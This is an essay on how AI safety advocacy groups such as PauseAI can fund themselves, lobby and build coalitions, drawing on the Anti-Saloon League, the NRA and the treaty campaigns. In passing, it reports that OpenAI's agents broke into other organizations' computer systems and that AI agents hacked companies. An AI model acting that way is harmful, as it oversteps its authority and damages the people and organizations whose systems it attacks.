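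PauseAI is far from these numbers. Its old roadmap listed more than 2,000 people on its Discord server. If each had paid $5 a month, they would have contributed $120,000 a year, but joining was free and most would probably not have paid. In the earlier example of 50 new volunteers a month, membership would level off at about 1,670 even at the better loss rate. Dues would then come to about $100,000 a year, a third of what PauseAI needs to survive.

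A group that relies on dues must also recruit constantly. If 30 percent of 5,000 members leave each year, it must find 1,500 new ones to keep its income steady. Someone also has to follow up on expired payment cards and thank people who renew, which could take up much of one person's job in a small organization.

PauseAI France is the best evidence that an AI advocacy chapter can begin to fund itself, with its own payroll and more than a hundred paying members. PauseAI describes it as its first self-sustaining chapter, and the chapter founded ten local groups in roughly the first half of 2026. But its success also depended on an amount of unpaid work that few chapters will receive. Fournes had worked on PauseAI full time for two years without pay, and spent most of that time building the French chapter.

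A hundred members paying $5 a month would bring in $6,000 a year, far less than one full-time employee costs at the French minimum wage. The chapter must therefore charge much more or have other income, most likely donations or grants. "Self-sustaining" here means that the chapter can raise what it needs without the center, which is valuable even if only a small part of the money comes from dues.

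An AI federation could start by raising only part of its budget from members. About 1,500 members giving $5 a month would provide roughly $82,000 a year after fees, enough in many places to pay for one organizer, the website and the shared tools. If every grant ended at once, the chapters would still have an organizer to call, and the federation would have time to look for other donors.

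## Turning support into pressure on lawmakers

In early 2013, soon after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, polls found that about nine in ten Americans wanted background checks for all gun buyers. That April, a proposal to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales won 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

AI regulation has similar poll numbers. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI systems. By early December, Congress still had not passed a law on the most advanced models.

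Majorities like these may change nothing because, as Wiblin argues, politicians respond to what voters will remember at an election. Lawmakers worry most about constituents who care enough about an issue to change their vote over it.

A small number of such voters can be enough. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district and the incumbent expects to win by 52,000 to 48,000. If 2,001 of the incumbent's supporters, about 2 percent of all voters, switch to the opponent, the incumbent loses. The opinions of people who would never switch over the issue make no difference. If the incumbent expects to win by 65,000 to 35,000, 15,001 supporters would have to switch. In a district like that, a threat is more believable in a primary, where fewer people vote.

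### The Anti-Saloon League

The Anti-Saloon League based its method on this arithmetic. Howard Hyde Russell, a minister, started it in Ohio in 1893, and it became a national body two years later. Russell recruited through Protestant churches, which already had buildings, weekly meetings and loyal members in nearly every town, instead of recruiting members one at a time. On an agreed Sunday, a League speaker took the pulpit, described the harm that saloons did, and asked people to sign cards pledging a small regular sum. This gave the League a steady income, a list of sympathetic voters, and a minister in each town who could report on local politicians.

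Churchgoers supplied the League's money and votes, but paid superintendents, many of them ministers, directed its work in each state. In effect, the League was a professional advocacy group that worked through other organizations' chapters.

The League asked candidates only how they would vote on liquor and ignored their party, their views on tariffs, and whether they drank. Warren Harding drank, but the League could accept him because he had voted for its constitutional amendment as a senator.

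The League made its reputation in Ohio's 1905 election. Republican governor Myron Herrick had weakened a bill that would let city neighborhoods vote to close their saloons, so the League told its supporters to vote for his Democratic opponent, John Pattison. Herrick had won his first election by more than 110,000 votes, but he lost this one by about 43,000 while other Republicans on the statewide ballot won. He would have won if some 21,500 of Pattison's voters, roughly 2 percent of the electorate, had voted for him instead. Many Ohioans were also angry at the Republican boss of Cincinnati, so the League can't take credit for the whole swing, but politicians still took the result as a warning.

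The League began with demands it could win. It first sought laws that let towns and counties close their saloons, then statewide bans, and began campaigning for a constitutional amendment only in 1913. In December 1914, the House voted 197 to 190 for an amendment, well short of the two-thirds it needed. The League worked to elect more supporters in 1916, and Congress approved the amendment in December 1917. By January 1919, enough states had ratified it.

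The new federal income tax also helped the League by making the government less dependent on taxing alcohol, and the war with Germany turned many Americans against brewers with German names. Without these events, the League might have had to settle for bans in most states, but it had spent two decades electing lawmakers who could use the opportunity.

Prohibition lasted less than fifteen years before the states completed its repeal in December 1933. Wayne Wheeler, the League's most effective lobbyist, died in 1927, and its leaders quarreled over whether to spend their money on enforcement or education. In 1928 the League campaigned hard against Al Smith, the Democratic candidate for president, which tied it more closely to the Republicans. During the Depression, church collections shrank and many voters wanted the jobs and tax revenue that legal alcohol would bring. Opponents also learned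 to organize, and in 1929 Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, founded a women's group for repeal that soon claimed more than a million members.

An intense minority can therefore win a law that many people dislike, but may lose it when its opponents become equally intense. AI advocates start with broader support, and a law on a few large companies would be easier to enforce than a ban on drinking. They could still use the League's single-question method, for example by asking every candidate whether they would vote for mandatory safety tests. An American charity can't endorse candidates, so a group that wanted to reward or punish candidates for their answers would need a separate political organization.

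### Gun owners and their opponents

The failed Senate vote of 2013 followed decades in which gun rights groups had been much better organized than gun control groups. Laschever and Meyer (2021), in *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, studied 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events such as mass shootings. Gun rights groups, which had more stable income, kept growing longer and depended much less on the news.

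In *Opposing Movement Strategy, Critical Events, and Policy Change*, Laschever (2017) followed two leading groups on each side of the gun control debate through the December 2012 Sandy Hook shooting. The figures below are yearly revenue in millions of dollars.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Rifle Association (gun rights) | 259.1 | 315.7 | 407.3 | 374.3 |
| Second Amendment Foundation (gun rights) | 6.3 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
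| Brady Campaign (gun control) | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Everytown (gun control) | 6.6 | 12.0 | 37.0 | 46.1 |

All four groups gained from the same event, but the National Rifle Association's (NRA's) revenue rose by about $148 million between 2011 and 2013, nearly three times what the other three raised together in 2013. Much of Everytown's growth came from the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. The Brady Campaign grew from 700 volunteers in 2012 to 2,000 in 2013, then lost 800 the next year. Laschever also found that the leading gun control group changed seven times between 1967 and 2014, while the NRA led the other side throughout.

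A basic NRA membership cost $40 a year and came with a magazine, insurance, discounts and access to training. Members could also change the leadership, and at the 1977 convention they removed officials who wanted to concentrate on hunting and marksmanship. Hardliners turned the organization firmly toward politics.

The political scientist Matthew Lacombe examined how the NRA turned gun ownership into an identity in *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (Good Authority, 2017). He read editorials in the NRA's magazine from 1930 to 2008 and found that nearly three-quarters of those on gun regulation presented it as an attack on gun owners' identity as law-abiding, patriotic people. He also read letters about gun control in four newspapers over the same years. Almost two-thirds of the pro-gun letters used similar language about identity, while far fewer than half of the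 letters supporting gun control did.

The letters changed as the editorials did, which suggests that the magazine influenced its readers but doesn't prove it, since the editors may have repeated what gun owners already felt. Surveys also show that NRA members are more likely to contact officials than other gun owners. Some of that difference must arise because people already inclined to contact officials are more likely to join. But the NRA's firearms programs may also contribute, since more than a million people a year attend them to learn to shoot and hear there what it means to be a gun owner.

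Gun control groups had little local or state organization. Goss explains in *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control* that their founders decided early not to build it. Instead, they lobbied for handgun bans, which alarmed gun owners without creating an equally committed group of supporters. Foundations were wary of the issue. The big women's federations might have supplied chapters, but they were in decline. The General Federation of Women's Clubs had two million members when it advocated gun control in the 1930s.

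Children's safety was the best recruiting appeal. Goss found that people who joined the Million Mom March of 2000 out of concern for children were more likely than other participants to stay active for months afterward. Local march groups became chapters of the Brady Campaign. After the Sandy Hook shooting, another mothers' group, Moms Demand Action, built 75 chapters in 37 states and merged into Everytown.

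In 2022 Congress passed its first major gun law in almost thirty years. These chapters may have helped, but the law also followed a school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, and came when the NRA was weak. Talking Points Memo's *Is The NRA Nightmare Almost Over?* reported that NRA membership had fallen by about a million since 2018, after revelations of lavish spending by its leaders. But an identity that people have held for decades can survive the decline of the organization that promoted it, and gun rights supporters kept winning in the states. The Trace (2024) reported that most states now let people carry guns without a permit, and that other gun groups had taken in some disaffected NRA members.

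AI advocates have a harder legislative task than the NRA, which mostly had to stop new laws. A bill can fail at many points in Congress, which now helps AI companies, while advocates have to get a bill through every stage. No group of voters yet sees itself as the people AI regulation protects, although parents come closest. An AI group could build on that identity among parents, but it should not copy the NRA's habit of describing its opponents as a hostile tribe. Worry about AI crosses party lines, and an identity tied to one party would lose much of that support.

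### From members to bargaining power

Having more members doesn't by itself win policy fights. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed a large sample of lobbying issues in Washington and compared the resources on each side. The side with more members won 50 percent of the time, as did the side with more campaign contributions. The side with more high-level allies in government won 78 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates how much allies help, because officials may prefer to join the side that is already winning.

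For *Prisms of the People*, Han, McKenna and Oyakawa (2021) looked for organizations in four very different states that had won more than their resources would predict, and studied how each had done it. In Arizona, immigrant-rights groups grew out of protests in Phoenix in 2010 and later helped win a higher minimum wage. New Virginia Majority pressed two governors of different parties to restore voting rights to people who had been in prison.

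The clearest comparison is between two campaigns for public preschool in Cincinnati. The first, between 2010 and 2013, was well funded and collected more than 5,000 signatures, but it failed. The AMOS Project, a network of congregations, then spent two years building a multiracial membership and planning a second campaign with its members. In November 2016, voters approved a tax for preschool and other schooling by a historic margin, while Donald Trump carried Ohio.

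Troy Jackson, who led AMOS, said a business leader once asked him in a meeting whether he was afraid of making people angry. He quickly said no. He later realized he could answer so quickly because his influence came from members to whom he was accountable, while others in the room owed theirs to their connections with wealthy people.

Han and colleagues conclude that such groups need members who are independent, committed and flexible. In 2018, for example, Faith in Minnesota organized people to become delegates who would help choose the Democratic candidate for governor. The delegates initially supported several different candidates, but when circumstances changed, many chose to stay with the group even if this meant giving up their first choice. This gave candidates a reason to bargain with the organization, because winning over its delegates one at a time was harder.

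Building this kind of loyalty takes work that a petition doesn't require. Members have to know one another, help plan the strategy, and trust the people who negotiate for them. They also need to discuss each result, so that a compromise doesn't look like a betrayal.

Dignam, an Australian reviewer of the book, objects that it suffers from survivorship bias because the researchers studied only successful organizations. The failed preschool campaign partly addresses this objection, since it took place in the same city, but the two campaigns differed in other ways. For example, the 2016 measure also funded existing schools, which gave more families a reason to vote for it. Dignam adds that there are other kinds of power, such as expertise, and that lessons from the United States may not apply elsewhere. The winning campaigns also concerned local or state policy, and none tried to restrain a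 powerful national industry.

The need for flexibility is awkward for PauseAI because its main demand is in its name. PauseAI UK considers the name a safeguard against the temptation to weaken the message. But a chapter that can accept only a pause has little to negotiate with until a government is ready to discuss one, so PauseAI UK also campaigns for smaller measures, including a law that would make developers liable for harm. Before a minister offers one of these measures, its members should discuss which they would accept as progress.

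### What AI groups have caused so far

PauseAI UK has done a good deal in Parliament on about £100,000 a year. In August 2025, it published an open letter in which more than 60 British politicians criticized Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments by not letting the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. That December, PauseAI UK proposed and helped organize a debate in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs discuss issues without binding votes. It sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Several of the letter's signatories took part in the debate.

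The Institute did get to test Google's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before its release. PauseAI UK points to the timing, but Google had several reasons to cooperate. *TIME* had reported on the missed test, and the Institute presumably wanted access to the new model. The letter plausibly added to the pressure, but there is no sign that it was decisive.

The chapter has a stronger claim to credit for the debate, because it proposed the debate and can show its memo and drafts. But ControlAI was briefing many of the same MPs at the time, and some MPs might have requested a debate without PauseAI, though probably not on that date or with those speeches. The two groups could partly settle who deserves credit by comparing their meeting records and asking each speaker what prompted them.

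PauseAI UK would like 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 in every constituency, though covering all 650 constituencies would take 13,000. It also imagines a march of a million people after an AI disaster. Its largest march so far, in February 2026, drew about 300. The chapter estimates that attendance doubles about every seven months, and at that rate it would take almost seven years to reach a million. Local volunteers are closer than a mass march to what usually influences an MP, and the chapter could begin with 20 in each of ten well-chosen constituencies.

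PauseAI US held its first national lobbying conference in Washington from April 11 to 14, 2026. Volunteers attended a workshop, met with the offices of their own representatives and senators, and demonstrated outside the Capitol. The organizers scheduled meetings for at least 60 people. Volunteers asked lawmakers to support an international treaty halting the most advanced AI and to speak publicly about extinction risk. They could also make the more modest request that lawmakers support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal.

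The conference clearly caused many of these meetings, since volunteers from places as distant as Alaska would not otherwise have been in those offices. The effect of the meetings is much harder to judge. One participant found the staff members' reactions difficult to read because being polite to visitors is part of their job. Another organizer followed up with his representative's office for weeks until it agreed to help, which suggests that persistence matters.

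By September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They would very likely have done so without PauseAI US's volunteers, because they had worked together on AI long before the April conference and OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other organizations' computer systems. A fairer test for PauseAI US is whether members of Congress who met its volunteers later signed on to bills more often than similar members who hadn't met them.

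Voters showed their feelings about AI most strongly in campaigns that AI safety groups did not lead. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

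Unlike most people worried about AI, these residents had a nearby project and a scheduled vote on it that would affect a decision. They would have voted much the same way if PauseAI had never existed. They didn't vote for a treaty, and many would be satisfied if the company built its data center in another county. Still, an AI group can learn from the results where people will turn out over AI and who organized them.

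### The bills in Congress

In December 2026 there were three serious proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Distinctive feature |
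|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |

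Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senators had also proposed narrower or more radical bills, including an AI kill switch bill from John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Hawley. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these three. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

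Congress has passed laws on narrower uses of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists as enacted, deals with intimate images published without consent, including fakes made with AI. The victims were easy to identify, and the law placed little burden on the leading AI developers.

The bills on advanced AI became stronger during 2026. The original FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described in July, was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. By December, the revised version left stronger state laws in place. Advocates had been asking for this, but several alarming incidents and the midterm elections also occurred between the two versions, and there is no good way to separate the effects of all three. The incidents probably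 explain the timing best. Advocates may have had more influence on the details, since lawmakers in a hurry tend to use ideas that others have already worked out.

All of these bills will expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which makes some of PauseAI US's earlier meetings more useful. In April, one delegation met only with Democratic offices, which had little influence over Republican-run committees but may soon help decide which bills get a hearing.

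President Trump could still veto a bill. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as opposed to regulation. His administration has since moved toward checking models before release and gave developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in a full House instead of 218. Advocates therefore need Republican votes even with Democrats in charge.

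### Which districts to organize first

PauseAI US had about 30 local groups in April 2026 and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year. If each group covered one House district, 30 groups would reach 7 percent of the 435 districts, and 75 would reach 17 percent. A group in a large city can draw volunteers from several districts. If each group covered two districts, with no overlaps, 30 groups would reach 60 districts and 75 would reach 150, well short of a majority.

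The Senate is easier to cover because every group has two senators. Thirty groups spread across 25 states could send constituents to half the Senate, while five groups in California would reach only two senators. For Senate coverage, a first group in a new state is therefore worth more than another in a state that already has several.

Chapters usually start where volunteers already live, which for AI groups often means big cities and university towns. Their representatives may hold safe seats and agree with the group already. To find out where a new chapter would matter most, an organizer can score each district on four questions:

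- **Openness:** could the representative still change position? (0 for no, up to 3 for undecided and interested)
- **Position:** how much influence does the representative have over the bill? (1 for an ordinary member, 3 for a seat on the committee that handles it)
- **Exposure:** how easily could a few thousand voters threaten the representative in a primary or general election? (1 to 3)
- **Local base:** how many constituents would attend a meeting? (1 for a few names on a list, 3 for a working chapter)

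Multiplying the scores works better than adding them, because pressure on a lawmaker who will never change position is wasted, however many volunteers live nearby. The districts below are hypothetical.

| District | Openness | Position | Exposure | Local base | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: big city, safe seat, already supports the bill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B: suburbs, close race, undecided committee member | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 27 |
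| C: rural, contested primary, recent vote against a data center | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| D: committee chair who has promised to block the bill | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

District B scores highest by a wide margin, even though the group has the most volunteers in District A. The scores are guesses, so the group should check whether different guesses would change the order. If the representative in B were much less open, with a score of 1, B's total would fall to 9, barely ahead of C. The organizer should then find out more about both districts before renting a room.

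District A's volunteers can still help by asking their representative to take a harder step, such as recruiting a Republican co-sponsor. They may also have friends in District B who would come to a first meeting.

In *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, an organizer who built a coalition of local groups estimates that starting one and getting a first meeting with a representative's office would now take about a month. The organizer had expected to need at least fifteen member groups to be taken seriously, but needed far fewer. A first meeting only provides access, and the group still needs enough people to return when a vote is near.

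The group should score its districts again in early 2027, once the new members have their committee seats. To test its own influence, it could also take the 40 highest-scoring districts without a chapter, sort them into 20 similar pairs, and choose by lottery which district in each pair gets an organizer first. A year later, it would compare how many representatives in each set had co-sponsored a bill. With so few districts, only a large difference would be convincing, such as 12 co-sponsors in the organized districts and 4 in the others.

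## Choosing allies and dividing the work

Even if PauseAI US reaches its goal of about 75 local groups, most House districts will have none. A group that needs more people or skills can recruit and train members itself, or find allies who already have what it needs.

A single organization that ran protests, briefed lawmakers, drafted bills and campaigned in elections would have one list of supporters, and a volunteer tired of marching could move to lobbying without joining another group. But some of these jobs interfere with each other. A lobbyist needs the trust of officials whom protesters may be denouncing, and one reckless protest could lead officials to refuse meetings with everyone who shares the organization's name.

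Specialized groups avoid much of this conflict, but each needs its own director, and they often apply to the same few funders. Separating two kinds of work makes sense when one could seriously damage the other, as with confrontational protest and private briefings. When the same volunteers can do both jobs well, such as meeting lawmakers and recruiting neighbors, a second organization mostly adds cost.

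### Moyer's four roles

Many activists divide the work using a scheme by the American organizer Bill Moyer. *The Four Roles of Social Activism*, an excerpt from his 2001 book *Doing Democracy*, argues that a successful movement needs four roles and that people can play each one well or badly. PauseAI's leaders have used the scheme to classify AI groups by role.

| Role | What it contributes | How it goes wrong | PauseAI's examples |
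|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Wins the public's respect by appealing to values most people share | Trusts official policy too easily | Science communicators, and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton |
| Rebel | Protests against wrongs and forces them into public view | Turns to violence, or uses tactics without a strategy | Groups that draw on general anti-AI feeling |
| Change agent | Educates and organizes the majority over many years | Promotes utopian ideas or a single issue in isolation | PauseAI |
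| Reformer | Gets solutions into law through lobbying, lawsuits and elections | Staff come to identify with officials more than with the grassroots | ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |

PauseAI expects most people to see it as a rebel because it holds protests, but it considers itself a change agent because it uses them to show how many ordinary people are worried. This is reasonable, but PauseAI chose its own role and left the least respectable one to others. Moyer also lists "tunnel vision," or advocating a single issue, as one way change agents fail, and PauseAI is a single-issue group by design.

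Moyer's roles can reduce quarrels by giving activists a reason to tolerate groups that work differently. Waging Nonviolence's *What role were you born to play in social change?* describes environmental groups near Philadelphia using the roles to work out how each would relate to a new green jobs campaign. The account comes from a trainer who renamed three of the roles with Moyer's permission.

The four-role scheme, however, is a practitioner's rule of thumb, as PauseAI acknowledges, and has had little systematic testing. The roles are so broad that someone looking back at almost any successful movement could find all four. A fair test would have researchers classify the groups in many movements without knowing which movements won, then check whether those with a missing role lost more often. Until someone does this, the scheme can help an organizer notice neglected work, but a missing role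 isn't enough reason to start a rebel group.

### Two coalitions that won treaties

PauseAI wants an international treaty, and two coalitions have won treaties against weapons since the 1990s. Six organizations that worked with war victims, cleared mines or defended human rights founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. Doctors opposed to nuclear war started the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Australia in 2007, and it copied much of the ICBL's approach.

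| | ICBL | ICAN |
|---|---|---|
| Member organizations when it won | More than 1,000 | More than 450, in about 100 countries |
| Central staff | One coordinator for most of the campaign | Fewer than ten in Geneva |
| Years from founding to an agreed treaty | 5 (1992–97) | 10 (2007–17) |
| Treaty in force | 1999 | 2021 |
| Who stayed out | The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, among others | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |

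Both coalitions asked very little of their members. Members had to endorse the goal of a ban, but they kept their own names, leaders and budgets, and campaigned in their own countries however they liked. The center tracked governments' positions, supplied arguments and brought campaigners to the negotiations. The ICBL was so informal that when it shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, it had no legal entity that could receive its half of the money.

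Friendly governments were just as important. UN talks on landmines worked by consensus, so any country could block a ban, and by 1996 they had produced only weak limits. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a full ban, whether or not the major powers came. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. ICAN's allies, including Austria and Mexico, also got around the veto by taking the issue to the UN General Assembly, which set up negotiations that no single country could stop.

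The landmine treaty has had some effect even on countries that never joined, since the trade in these mines has nearly ended and far fewer countries make them. But the United States approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024, and five European countries near Russia gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty. The nuclear treaty has not removed any warheads.

An AI treaty of this kind would be weaker still if the United States and China stayed out, because their companies build nearly all the most advanced models. Giving up landmines protects many people in the countries that do it, whereas giving up superintelligence offers little protection if someone else builds it. Smaller countries do have one source of leverage that ICAN's allies lacked, which is the supply of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them, and most of the chips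 come from factories in Taiwan.

Two Nobel Prize winners are also a biased sample. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, has a similar structure and includes some of the same organizations, but it began in 2013 and still has no treaty. A loose coalition with a tiny staff is a cheap way to pursue a treaty but doesn't guarantee one.

### The AI coalitions of 2026

AI safety groups were late to build coalitions. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* criticizes almost all the major organizations for not having tried coalition-building or activism. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* explains that advocates had mostly preferred an "inside game," taking jobs at AI companies, in government and at research institutes. Several coalitions with quite different members and demands formed in 2026.

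Irreplaceable is the broadest of the American coalitions. It launched in August, and its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national labor unions, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Its plan to win binding federal rules by 2030 relies on labor, consumer, child safety and climate organizations first agreeing on a shared agenda. It will then ask every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown."

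Its first big test was the National Walkout to Freeze AI on October 20, 2026. Irreplaceable first listed 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and Humans in Control, and a later version of its page listed 22. Rallies took place across 50 US cities and college campuses. KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

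There is no reliable national attendance total. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described plans for a mass walkout two days beforehand, so it couldn't report attendance. If each of the 50 places had drawn 24 people, the total would have been 1,200, but this is only a rough guide because some rallies may have been much larger. Still, organizing 50 events within three months of launching is more impressive than the San Francisco crowd. Irreplaceable could find out what it gained by checking how many of the 50 places held another event by spring.

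The Pro-Human AI Coalition works mainly through institutions. It has more than 50 member organizations on four continents, including the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital and an AI governance program at Oxford. Unlike the declaration with a similar name, it has its own chief executive and executive director. The Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt founded, sit on its steering committee with three other organizations.

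One of the coalition's five programs coordinates policy work, and another helps countries other than the United States and China act together, much as Canada and Austria did on weapons. A third designs AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair." Members who want to build better AI may not support a pause on the most advanced systems, and some AI safety advocates think that releasing powerful models openly is dangerous. The coalition therefore looks more useful for sharing plans and contacts than for making one hard demand.

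In Britain, PauseAI allied with Pull the Plug, a grassroots group that objects to big technology companies' control over AI. Pull the Plug's *About Us* page says the group is not anti-AI and wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. If the government refuses, the group promises to set up an assembly itself.

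Their joint march through London on February 28, 2026, was the first by a coalition of AI activist groups, according to PauseAI's invitation. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that other speakers, including an academic who had won a class action against Apple, had different concerns. PauseAI counted 300 participants, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered thousands. PauseAI's figure is more credible because organizers seldom undercount their own march.

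By the end of the year the two groups were marching separately. On December 5, Pull the Plug led hundreds of people to Downing Street, with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, as co-organizer. Two weeks earlier, PauseAI had held what it called its largest rally yet. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that about 1,000 people attended that rally, without explaining who counted. If that figure is right, PauseAI alone drew more people than the coalition had in February, and more than the roughly 700 expected from its earlier rate of growth.

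News probably accounts for much of the increase. In September, after reports of AI agents hacking companies, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Even if only 20,000 signed up, a rally of 1,000 people equals 5 percent of that number.

### How broad should a coalition be?

The best argument for a broad alliance is that other campaigns include people with something immediate to lose. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026), in Socialist Worker, reports that 35 people came to the December march by coach from north Devon, where a company wants to build a huge data center near Great Torrington. More people came from that one rural area than attended the October rally outside OpenAI. Hundreds of residents had attended public meetings about the plan, and a local farmer and councillor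 was worried about water after a severe drought. American opponents of data centers have also won nearly all their local votes.

Allies bring different strengths, and different concessions might satisfy them. The table gives plausible examples, since none of these groups is uniform.

| Possible ally | What it could add | What might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Data center opponents | Committed residents and local votes | Moving the building, or cutting its use of water and power |
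| Labor unions | Dues, staff and experience of bargaining | Job protections and a say over AI at work |
| Child safety groups | Parents, and sympathy in both parties | Age limits and rules for chatbots |
| Religious groups | Regular meetings and trusted local leaders | Limits on AI that imitates or replaces people |

A company could make every concession in the last column and still continue developing superintelligence. If an AI risk group spends a year winning those concessions, its allies may then stop campaigning. A freeze on AI development is an attractive joint demand because it gives each partner something. Residents would face fewer new data centers, workers would have more time to adjust, and safety researchers could catch up. But the partners may disagree about when to end the freeze. A union might agree to end it in return for a deal on jobs, while PauseAI would want proof that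 humans can control the next generation of models.

A group's own members can also dilute its message. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. The chapter responds by keeping extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists. If someone raises data centers, volunteers stick to the facts and return to extinction.

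Another participant relayed a more worrying objection. Inexperienced activists might build a lot of political support, and more skilled players might then take control of it. For example, AI companies could set up a sham self-regulatory body, get it a role in deciding which research is allowed, and use it to block competitors while continuing their own work. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads, is a common but disputed example of an industry capturing its regulator.

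PauseAI replied that a clear demand and a structured organization make a movement harder to take over. One of its volunteers said that when someone proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a representative of another chapter who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies might use them the way they had used misleading environmental claims. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that experienced allies can protect a movement from capture as well as expose it to new demands.

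Groups can get many of the benefits of a broad coalition by agreeing on one narrow demand. Members of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines disagreed about many things, but they all endorsed the same ban. AI advocacy groups could likewise agree on a one-sentence demand, let each partner add its own reasons, and write down what would count as winning and who may negotiate. If they can't agree on a demand, they can still march together or exchange information about lawmakers.

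### Whether partisan allies are dangerous

Many of Irreplaceable's partners are progressive groups, and several regularly oppose President Trump. Some AI safety advocates fear that working with them will turn Republicans against regulation. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a short LessWrong post, argues instead that a politician who adopts a popular position gains support without making the position less popular. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis despite intense partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders opposed a brand of surveillance camera, many conservatives said they disliked him but agreed with him.

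On this view, AI advocates need anyone with a large audience, and many of the largest audiences are partisan. The post also favors funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk. It argues that Trump may be the only person who could bring about a freeze alone, and that persuading him to risk a stock market fall will probably take heavy political pressure.

These examples are about policies whose downsides many voters had already felt or seen. Superintelligence is less familiar, so people may rely more on their party's position. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed that students judged a welfare policy largely by which party supported it, even when the policy contradicted their usual beliefs.

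Climate change is a closer cautionary example. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage and found that Democratic politicians' messages about climate change were common, and that Republican voters seem to have become more skeptical partly in reaction to them. If AI follows the same pattern, allying with a famous Democrat could bring attention this year but lose Republican votes later. The parties already differ by 22 percentage points on whether AI is developing too quickly.

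The post is right that a movement can't grow large without some partisan allies. The danger is having nearly all the visible allies on one side. Advocates can support separate progressive and conservative groups that make the same request in their own words, and have a Republican and a Democrat introduce it together. They could also run regular polls on AI regulation that don't name any politician, to see whether Republican support falls after a prominent Democrat campaigns for it.

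### What radicals do to moderates

Allies may also use different tactics. A radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's more extreme groups do to its moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines popularized the idea in the 1980s, after finding that moderate civil rights organizations received much more outside money as Black protest grew more militant. White donors may have wanted to strengthen the leaders they found less threatening.

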